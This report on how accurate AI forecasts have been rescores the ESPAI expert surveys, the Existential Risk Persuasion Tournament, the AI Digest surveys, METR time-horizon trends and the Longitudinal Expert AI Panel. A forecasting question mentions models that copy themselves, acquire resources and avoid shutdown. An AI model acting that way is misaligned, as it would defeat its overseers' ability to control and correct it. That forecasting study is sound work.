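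The one-year slip for LEGO is what the 2016 respondents' own answers implied, and seven other tasks with ten-year medians also slipped by one year. This could be partly a coincidence of round numbers, since people who would once have said "ten years" now said "five", and 16 of the 32 medians in 2022 were exactly five years. But the one-year slips don't suggest that people were repeating the same wait regardless of the date.

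Sliding is more visible where the deadline had already gone by.

| Task | 2016 median wait | Further wait implied if not feasible by mid-2022 | 2022 median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 5 years | 2.6 years | 3 years |
| Atari after 20 minutes' play | 5 years | 2.6 years | 5 years |
| Laundry | 5.5 years | 2.6 years | 5 years |
| Phone banking | 6 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |

For three of the four tasks, respondents in 2022 predicted nearly the same wait as respondents had in 2016, and about twice the wait that should have remained according to the 2016 answers. That fits the sliding-date hypothesis, but forecasters may also learn from a missed date that a task is harder than it looked, and reasonably add time. The medians alone can't show whether forecasters learned from failure or say "about five years" out of habit.

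The tasks AI had already solved are a better test, because there was no failure to learn from. The predicted wait for poker rose from three years in 2016 to five years in 2022, although AI had already won at it by then. The predicted date therefore moved eight years later, more than for any other task on the list and more than the six years a fixed wait would produce.

Grace and colleagues' comparison with 2016 closely matches Alexander's. In theirs, 15 of 18 tasks (83%) moved later and three moved earlier. In his, which covers all 32 tasks, 27 (84%) moved later and five moved earlier. The two used different figures. Grace and colleagues compare combined forecasts that pool both kinds of question, while Alexander's 2016 dates are the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question. Since the results still agree, the shift to later dates is unlikely to come from either method.

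Grace and colleagues report the drift as a change of opinion, while Alexander treats it as evidence about accuracy, which requires comparing it with what happened. For eight of the nine tasks that he counted as achieved in the 2022 comparison, the predicted dates had moved later since 2016, so the experts had become more pessimistic about tasks that AI had just done or was about to do.

### Scores since 2023

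Nobody seems to have published a full rescoring of either round since Levermore and Alexander. Grace and colleagues (2025) discuss how forecasts changed and why they may be unreliable, but they don't grade them against outcomes in their main analysis. AI Impacts likewise presents the 2024 round as a record of what researchers now expect.

Later writers mostly repeat the 2022 result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, claims that AI has surprised experts for more than a decade. It uses the history essay and the factoid questions as examples of tasks that experts wrongly thought were years away. That is fair for the 2022 round, but the 2016 experts predicted almost exactly when AI would write the essay and expected it to answer factoid questions a year before it did, so these two examples don't support a claim about the whole decade.

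The 2016 predictions can now be scored again, because ten years have passed, but the new score would be less informative than one might hope. Under Levermore's rounding rule, 19 of the 32 tasks had a 50% chance of being feasible by mid-2026, so each gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it became feasible. A grader can still test calibration by checking whether about half of those 19 tasks became feasible.

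The other 13 tasks decide it. Nine stood at 90%, and Levermore had already counted four of these as achieved by 2023 (poker, grouping objects, sorting and factoid questions). The remaining four count as 10%, and one of them, the Putnam competition, is a clear miss, since AI reached that standard decades before its median date. That leaves eight verdicts still to settle:

- StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes' play, laundry and phone banking, which the experts thought almost certain by mid-2026
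- publishable theorems, a bestselling novel and translating a newly discovered language, which they thought unlikely

The experts' ten-year score will be 0.18 if they are right on all eight and 0.38 if they are wrong on all eight. Each error adds 0.025, so they will beat someone who said 50% to everything only if they are wrong on no more than two. StarCraft and Angry Birds are probably feasible by now, which would help them. But they would reach that limit of two errors if a grader accepted that machines can produce publishable theorems and a laundry trial failed.

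## Whether accuracy on near questions supports distant forecasts

Even if graders settled all eight verdicts in the experts' favour, that would be a reason to believe their date for HLMI only if accuracy carries over from near questions to distant ones. People who make this inference use it in two ways, which need different evidence:

- **Comparing forecasters.** If one person or group did better than another on near milestones, their distant forecast deserves more weight. For this to help, the two must differ in near accuracy by more than luck and must disagree about the distant event. Whatever made one of them better also has to matter decades out.
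- **Correcting a whole group.** If researchers' dates for near milestones were too late on average, their date for HLMI is probably too late as well, and should move earlier. Nobody has to be better than anybody else, but whatever caused the near errors must also affect the distant date.

Each ESPAI respondent was asked about only a few tasks, which is too few to compare individuals. The best test so far comes from a tournament in which the same people answered many near questions and many distant ones.

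### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, chosen for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate. They answered 172 questions, some due within two or three years and others in 2030, 2050 or 2100. One of the project's aims, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was to measure how accuracy on the shorter-term questions relates to accuracy on the longer-term ones.

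Participants first forecast in private, then debated in teams and could revise their answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that teammates voted on whose explanations were most useful and the winners got cash prizes. Few people changed their minds. At the end, the AI experts still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. A record of accuracy on near-term questions would be most useful for weighing an eightfold disagreement like this.

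Neither group was a random sample. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting.

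### How the near forecasts scored

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the questions in its existential risk forecasting tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's report, found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of the participant groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

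Every group underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it most. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
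| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events came largely from the same advance in language models. If they amount to a single event, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but only if the events were independent.

The climate questions are a reason for caution about using the experts' better results in this table to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, where the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, where the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In both fields the experts expected more progress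 than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have had real insight, or experts may simply expect a lot of progress in their own fields, and AI happened to progress quickly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Individuals failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The medians probably beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

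The no-change rule also shows that a method can have a good record on near questions and still be useless for distant ones. Over two or three years it did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. When applied to 2100, it implies that AI will never get beyond its 2022 level, which AI passed within months.

Finally, the institute compared each participant's accuracy on near questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about 2100.

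### Why the missing correlation is weak evidence

The tournament would probably have produced much the same result even if accuracy on near questions were a moderately useful guide to distant forecasts, so the result is not proof that such accuracy is worthless.

The main problem is that participants with different views about 2100 mostly agreed about 2024, with those most and least worried about AI giving surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run questions. Two people who make the same near-term forecasts get the same score whatever happens, so their scores can't support one view of the distant future over the other. In September 2024, before the scoring, Karger predicted that the results would be "muddled" because the start of an exponential curve looks like a flat line.

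Forecasters who nearly agree about the next few years can disagree widely about later ones. Suppose a measure of AI ability stands at 1. One forecaster expects it to rise by 0.5 every year, and another expects it to grow by 40% a year. Their forecasts for two years from now are 2.0 and 1.96, which no realistic test could tell apart, but their forecasts for 20 years from now are 11 and 837.

Luck also makes real correlations harder to detect. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two measures. With so little spread in skill, the reliability of the near score may be low, say 0.3. Distant risk estimates are noisy too. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages,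 their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude, though an employee thought the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed. If the reliability of the participants' distant estimates is 0.6, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Even that margin is too generous, because it treats each participant as a separate test when all of them were scored on the same 38 outcomes, only a few of which were about AI. If language models had stalled in 2023, the people who expected little from AI would have scored better, and the correlation between accuracy and views on AI risk could have been different. Combining fields in one score also dilutes that correlation, since skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen has no obvious bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

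Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They argue that this is what one would expect if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of embarrassment. If so, distant forecasts may lack the care that produces good near ones. However, someone who sincerely expects exponential growth would show the same pattern, so the pattern can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

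The Forecasting Research Institute next looked for near questions on which the two camps would have to give different forecasts. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In Karger's account, the worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After each participant had worked for perhaps 50 to 100 hours, the best question they found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

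One of their questions shows why the figure is so low. It asked whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut off. The sceptics said a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. Because they were nearly sure the answer would be no, they expected to learn almost nothing from it. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if the answer was no.

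Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group gave a 40% chance of an AI disaster (extinction, or a collapse in population and wellbeing) within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Near questions might eventually help with such a dispute, but the participants did not expect any question resolving by 2030 to help much.

### Should the date for human-level AI move earlier?

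Correcting a whole group's forecasts avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't matter whether some members were better forecasters than others. The tournament's participants underestimated progress on all four AI outcomes, and the 2022 ESPAI respondents underestimated it on the language tasks that ChatGPT could soon do. It is unclear how much to adjust HLMI forecasts for such errors.

The answer depends on two correlations. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors on any two near milestones, and *d* the correlation between the error on a near milestone and the error on HLMI. If there are *n* near milestones and the errors are of similar typical size, the best simple correction applies this share of the average near error to the distant forecast:

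share = *nd* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose four milestones took half as long as forecast. The 2022 ESPAI round gave a median wait of 37 years for HLMI. Errors are measured as ratios in the results below, so a full correction would halve that wait.

| How closely the errors are related | *r* | *d* | Share carried over | Corrected wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly, for all milestones including HLMI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 94% | 19 years |
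| Moderately, for all milestones including HLMI | 0.3 | 0.3 | 63% | 24 years |
| Moderately for near milestones, weakly for HLMI | 0.3 | 0.1 | 21% | 32 years |
| Strongly for near milestones, weakly for HLMI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12% | 34 years |

In the last case, the share would still be only about 12% with a hundred benchmarks instead of four. It depends mainly on how much errors in benchmark forecasts have in common with errors in HLMI forecasts, which nobody can measure until HLMI arrives.

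There are good reasons to think near and distant questions have a lot in common. Progress on mathematics, exams and reading depended on more computing power, more money and more general methods, and a forecaster who underestimated those would also predict many other abilities too late. Faster software progress can also speed up research on the remaining problems, including robotics.

Accuracy on near questions may not support forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), mainly because HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest one. Early success at exam questions brings HLMI closer only if it also speeds up the last task. As Levermore noted, the 2016 respondents predicted dates that were too late for writing and coding but too early for games and robotics. If physical work is the last to be automated, their over-optimism about robotics is a reason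 to move the HLMI date later.

Benchmarks may also be poor proxies for the work they are meant to represent. A typical benchmark is a fixed set of short questions with known answers, so it is easy to score and easy for labs to target. Many jobs involve long projects with unclear goals and results that nobody can check quickly. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about MMLU, because labs put so much effort into tests of that kind, and still be about right on when machines will be able to run a building site. The Olympiad result is harder to dismiss this way because the problems are new each year and require long proofs, but they are still clear questions with agreed answers.

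Participants in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't generally pessimistic about technology. A correction based on the AI benchmarks should therefore apply only to AI forecasts, and is best supported for tasks done on a computer whose results are easy to check.

A correction also has to start from the right forecast. The 2022 respondents had not seen ChatGPT, but those in 2023 and 2024 had, and they gave earlier dates. The largest correction in the table halves the wait, which moves the 2022 median from 2060 to about 2042, the date the 2024 respondents gave without any correction. Halving the wait in the 2024 forecast too would count the same surprise twice.

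A correction also can't close the gap between HLMI and full automation, because halving both waits forecast in 2022 would still leave the dates more than 50 years apart. The evidence gives some support for moving the 2022 HLMI date earlier, though it can't establish by how much, and little support for moving the latest survey's HLMI date earlier.

### Long-range forecasts in other fields

If accuracy on near questions generally carries over to distant ones, older forecasts on other subjects should show it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them.

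Many older long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean almost anything. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. But forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Most forecasting exercises also had no plan for checking the answers, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. The ESPAI does better on several of these points.

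Muehlhauser also points out that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters known, were made only one to six months ahead. Anyone who cites superforecasters' reputation in support of a forecast for 2030, let alone 2100, is therefore already assuming that accuracy on near questions carries over to distant ones. An earlier project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also led the Good Judgment Project, covered longer periods. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in that project fell towards chance by less than people suggest when they cite it as showing that experts do no better than chance five years out.

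A few of the questions in that earlier project ran for 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last came due in 2022. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and well-informed generalists had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders.

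Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat the no-change rule by a wide margin at 10 and 25 years. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over generalists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation as the forecasts reached further ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, found that the proliferation specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast. At 25 years, a specialist would rank a country that acquired nuclear weapons above one that didn't about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for a generalist.

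This is the best evidence that accuracy can carry over, since the specialists who were ahead early stayed ahead for decades. But it comes from one of the two subjects, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions in a quiet period. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI has changed quickly.

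Researchers also tested directly whether accuracy on near questions supports distant forecasts. In 1997, participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat over periods of up to a century. None were used between then and 2022, so the proliferation specialists, who had given lower probabilities, scored better than the other participants. The table gives the average estimates.

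| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Knowing which group had been more accurate did not help in judging the forecasts for longer periods, because the two groups' forecasts for those periods agreed. The 2022 tournament had the opposite problem, since its forecasters agreed about the near future but disagreed about the distant one. Accuracy on near questions can help in choosing between distant forecasts only when the forecasters disagree about both.

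The two groups also seem to have reached their distant forecasts differently. A constant 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over a century (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which matches the specialists' forecast. A constant 13% per decade compounds to 75%, far above the others' 42%. The others may have expected the risk to fall over time, or they may never have connected the two answers. If they didn't connect them, an error in their near forecast would reveal little about their distant one.

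The specialists' better record on nuclear war also depends on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than everyone else's 0.73.

### What the 2030 questions can add

The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. They include the employment effects of AI, spending on computer research and the share of the US economy that comes from software. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

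The 2030 results will let the Forecasting Research Institute check whether the people who forecast best over two or three years also did best over eight. That is a much shorter step than going from benchmarks to HLMI, but the same people will have forecast both periods, on questions that include AI. The next date after 2030 is 2050, eight years past the most recent ESPAI median for HLMI.

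## Short-dated questions and comparison with simple trends

A survey could improve on the ESPAI by asking many questions that resolve within a year or two, settling each with a number that somebody publishes anyway, and asking again the following year. Using published numbers prevents most disputes about wording, and short dates let researchers see failures as well as successes long before 2030.

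Repeating the survey each year matters more than asking many questions at once. Suppose errors on questions about the same year have a correlation of 0.3, because one unexpected advance affects many answers. By the correction used earlier for the ESPAI tasks, 50 questions about a single year are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones. Ten questions a year for five years are equivalent to about 13.5, if errors in different years are independent. That assumption is generous, since people who underestimate something one year may do so again the next.

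Forecasters' scores also need to be compared with those of mechanical rules, such as assuming no change or continuing the recent trend. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either of these rules. If experts can't beat such a rule, their forecasts add nothing to it, even when their errors are small.

### A survey about 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers, ran a survey of this kind with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the 421 respondents' predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later reported the outcomes.

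| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
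| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher for cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher for autonomy risk | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
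| OpenAI rates a model High for persuasion risk | Medium | 40% chance | Void |

The five benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and all were more accurate than assuming no change. The revenue forecast was too, although it was only about half the true figure. On public concern, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the median respondent's forecast.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through. People who answered before the announcement gave a median below 24%, a score o3 reached before the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, those who answered afterwards were somewhat too high. The two errors partly cancelled in the combined median.

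Respondents' written reasons help explain the larger misses. On Cybench, many described the test as hard without extrapolating from past scores. Others thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave the best score so far as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents had predicted a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, halving the error.

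Respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They expected labs to train their models for this popular test and scores to rise quickly to its ceiling. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and can't fully explain why the score stopped near 81%. On biological risk, respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

The revenue question also had an out-of-date starting value, because OpenAI's figure came from August 2024. A better estimate of total revenue at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even starting from $6.4 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

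For the three OpenAI ratings that resolved, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. This score depends heavily on how the biological question was resolved. Using OpenAI's own ratings made the questions easy to settle until the company replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues expected the change to void both the biological and persuasion questions, but the organisers eventually counted the biological one as a yes. If they had voided it, the score would have been 0.14.

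About 110 to 150 people per question also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over the seven numerical questions was 77%, so these respondents were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident about revenue. Although many people gave ranges, this tests their calibration on only seven outcomes.

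### Who answered, and what their accuracy supports

The sample was very different from the ESPAI's. AI Digest recruited respondents through its X account, its newsletter and personal contacts. About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, but this date is not comparable with the ESPAI's date for HLMI because the question covered only cognitive tasks.

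AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts would put the world roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, but the survey gives little support for this. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think high scores are weak evidence that human-level AI is close, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't count against their view.

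### Choosing the simple rule

A trend can be continued in several ways, and the choice among them can matter as much as a forecaster's judgement. The best OSWorld score was 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. The table shows three ways to continue this rise for another 12 months, assuming the first rise took eight months.

| Method | Prediction for end of 2025 | Error against 72.6% |
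|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of points per month | 43% | 30 points |
| Add the same amount per month to the log of the odds | 54% | 19 points |
| Multiply by the same factor per month | 69% | 3 points |
| Median respondent | 60% | 13 points |

The respondents beat two of the three rules. The third rule, which beat them, would have predicted a score of nearly 200% a year later, so no one could have used it as a general method. The log-odds rule never predicts a score above 100% and is the more natural choice for a test score.

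A trend forecast also depends on the length of the period used to measure growth. The survey listed OpenAI's annualised revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. Growth at the same rate would bring it to $18.2 billion in December 2025. Extending Anthropic's listed growth in the same way adds $6.3 billion, and holding xAI at $0.1 billion brings the total to about $25 billion. This is much closer to the outcome than the respondents' forecast of $16 billion. But if OpenAI's growth is measured only from June 2024, when its listed revenue was $3.4 billion, the total is about $12 billion.

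With this much freedom in choosing a trend rule, anyone who knows the answer can find one that beats the experts or one that loses to them. Survey organizers should therefore publish the rule along with the questions.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

The most widely used trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the longest horizon at about one hour and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

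A horizon that starts at *H* and doubles every *D* months reaches *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. There are 20 months between March 2025 and November 2026.

| Rule | Doublings | Predicted horizon | Compared with 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 hour | 27 times too short |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.9 | 7.2 hours | 3.7 times too short |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours | 1.7 times too long |

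A forecaster in March 2025 could have used the seven-month doubling rule, which missed by a wide margin, though by far less than assuming no change. The 3.6-month figure was not yet available. It overshoots because growth averaged one doubling every 4.2 months over the whole period and was faster towards the end.

METR changed its tasks during these 20 months, so the comparison is not exact. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that an updated task set gave a faster trend than the original, and the 27-hour figure comes from another set of new, harder tasks. The seven-month rule would have been right only if the new tasks made horizons look 3.7 times longer than the old ones did. If they made horizons look twice as long, the 27-hour horizon would be 13.5 hours on the old scale and the average doubling time would be 5.3 months, still shorter than seven.

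METR had warned in March 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster who fitted the trend only to recent models would have made a more accurate forecast, but from fewer models and with a greater risk of extending a temporary burst.

Forecasters can also adjust a trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the older trend implied less than 20. This adjustment was in the right direction but too small. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reported a month later that 24 hours already looked too low, and METR has since reported 27 hours on the new tasks.

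Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI quickly taking over AI research. The group graded its own predictions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and put actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted speed. The scenario's largest error was to expect more public concern about AI than there was, a mistake the median respondent to the AI Digest survey also made.

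### The 2026 round so far

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. They resolve at the end of December, so there are no final scores yet. Copies of several questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, show what its traders expected early in the year.

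In early March, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months. This is close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November, but the survey will calculate its own figure by fitting a line to every model that set a record in the preceding 12 months. A single lucky measurement therefore matters less than it would in a question about the longest horizon. The result also depends on scores from late 2025. METR's updated tasks raised those scores, which made growth in 2026 look slower.

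In February, the odds in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median best score of about 64% by the end of 2026 on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Less than six months earlier, the best models had solved under 10% of these problems.

Cotra's ten other predictions for 2026 were five tasks given about an 80% chance each and five harder ones given about 20%, for an expected total of five successes. By mid-August, *Hurtling through 2026* counted two as clearly met: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three others were undecided: writing a publishable mathematics paper, making a simple visual novel and organising a child's birthday party. Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. The count does not clearly confirm this, because a steady pace would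 have produced about three successes by then and the true number was between two and five.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who receive five or six questions about once a month. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

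The design deals with several weaknesses of the ESPAI. A panelist who completes every survey answers at least 60 questions a year, compared with four tasks per respondent in the ESPAI, so the institute can eventually compare individual panelists. It pays experts about $167 per survey and ties further rewards to accuracy. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and explains every forecast in writing.

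The experts who responded to the first survey were not representative of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for this and find that it barely changes the results, but weighting can't show what the lab employees who declined would have said.

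Few of the panel's questions have reached their forecast dates. The earliest was about the best FrontierMath score by 1 January 2026, excluding Tier 4. Panelists learned that the best score in April 2025 was 19%, and the AI Digest survey resolved its own FrontierMath question at 40.7% at the end of that year. The median expert on the panel expected 75% by 2030. If scores kept rising by as many points per month as they did from April to December 2025, they would pass 75% in early 2027. Most of the panel's other early questions have forecast dates in 2027, including those on driverless taxis, electricity use and investment.

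The April to May 2026 survey included a question that comes due at the end of December. It used a stricter version of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts for the end of the year:

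| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two forecasts. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from there to 3.5 hours in less than three weeks.

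The experts' forecast for December nearly matches the old trend of doubling every seven months, which would take 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. But their date for eight hours implies a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, and the experts allowed three years or more for it. Even the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. The two medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no individual expert held both views. Still, anyone who used the panel's answers as a trajectory would be assuming that a trend METR had measured for years was about to slow to a fraction of its former speed.

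### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and only one had been solved at the time.

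Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 per year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution within *t* years would be 1 − e^(−0.04*t*), or about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for the first two dates were close to these figures, which assume no acceleration from AI. Experts who gave low probabilities often mentioned this rate, while those who gave high ones mostly ignored it or argued that AI had changed it.

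On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took part. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, found with the company's model Claude. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof.

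Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI's system drew on work by two mathematicians. The dispute affects who gets credit, but it matters much less for a question that also counts substantial assistance from AI. The prize rules could matter more, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Many panelists who gave low forecasts thought this delay made a yes by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible. AI has met the condition if the question requires only a solution, but the answer for 2027 will be no if it requires the prize.

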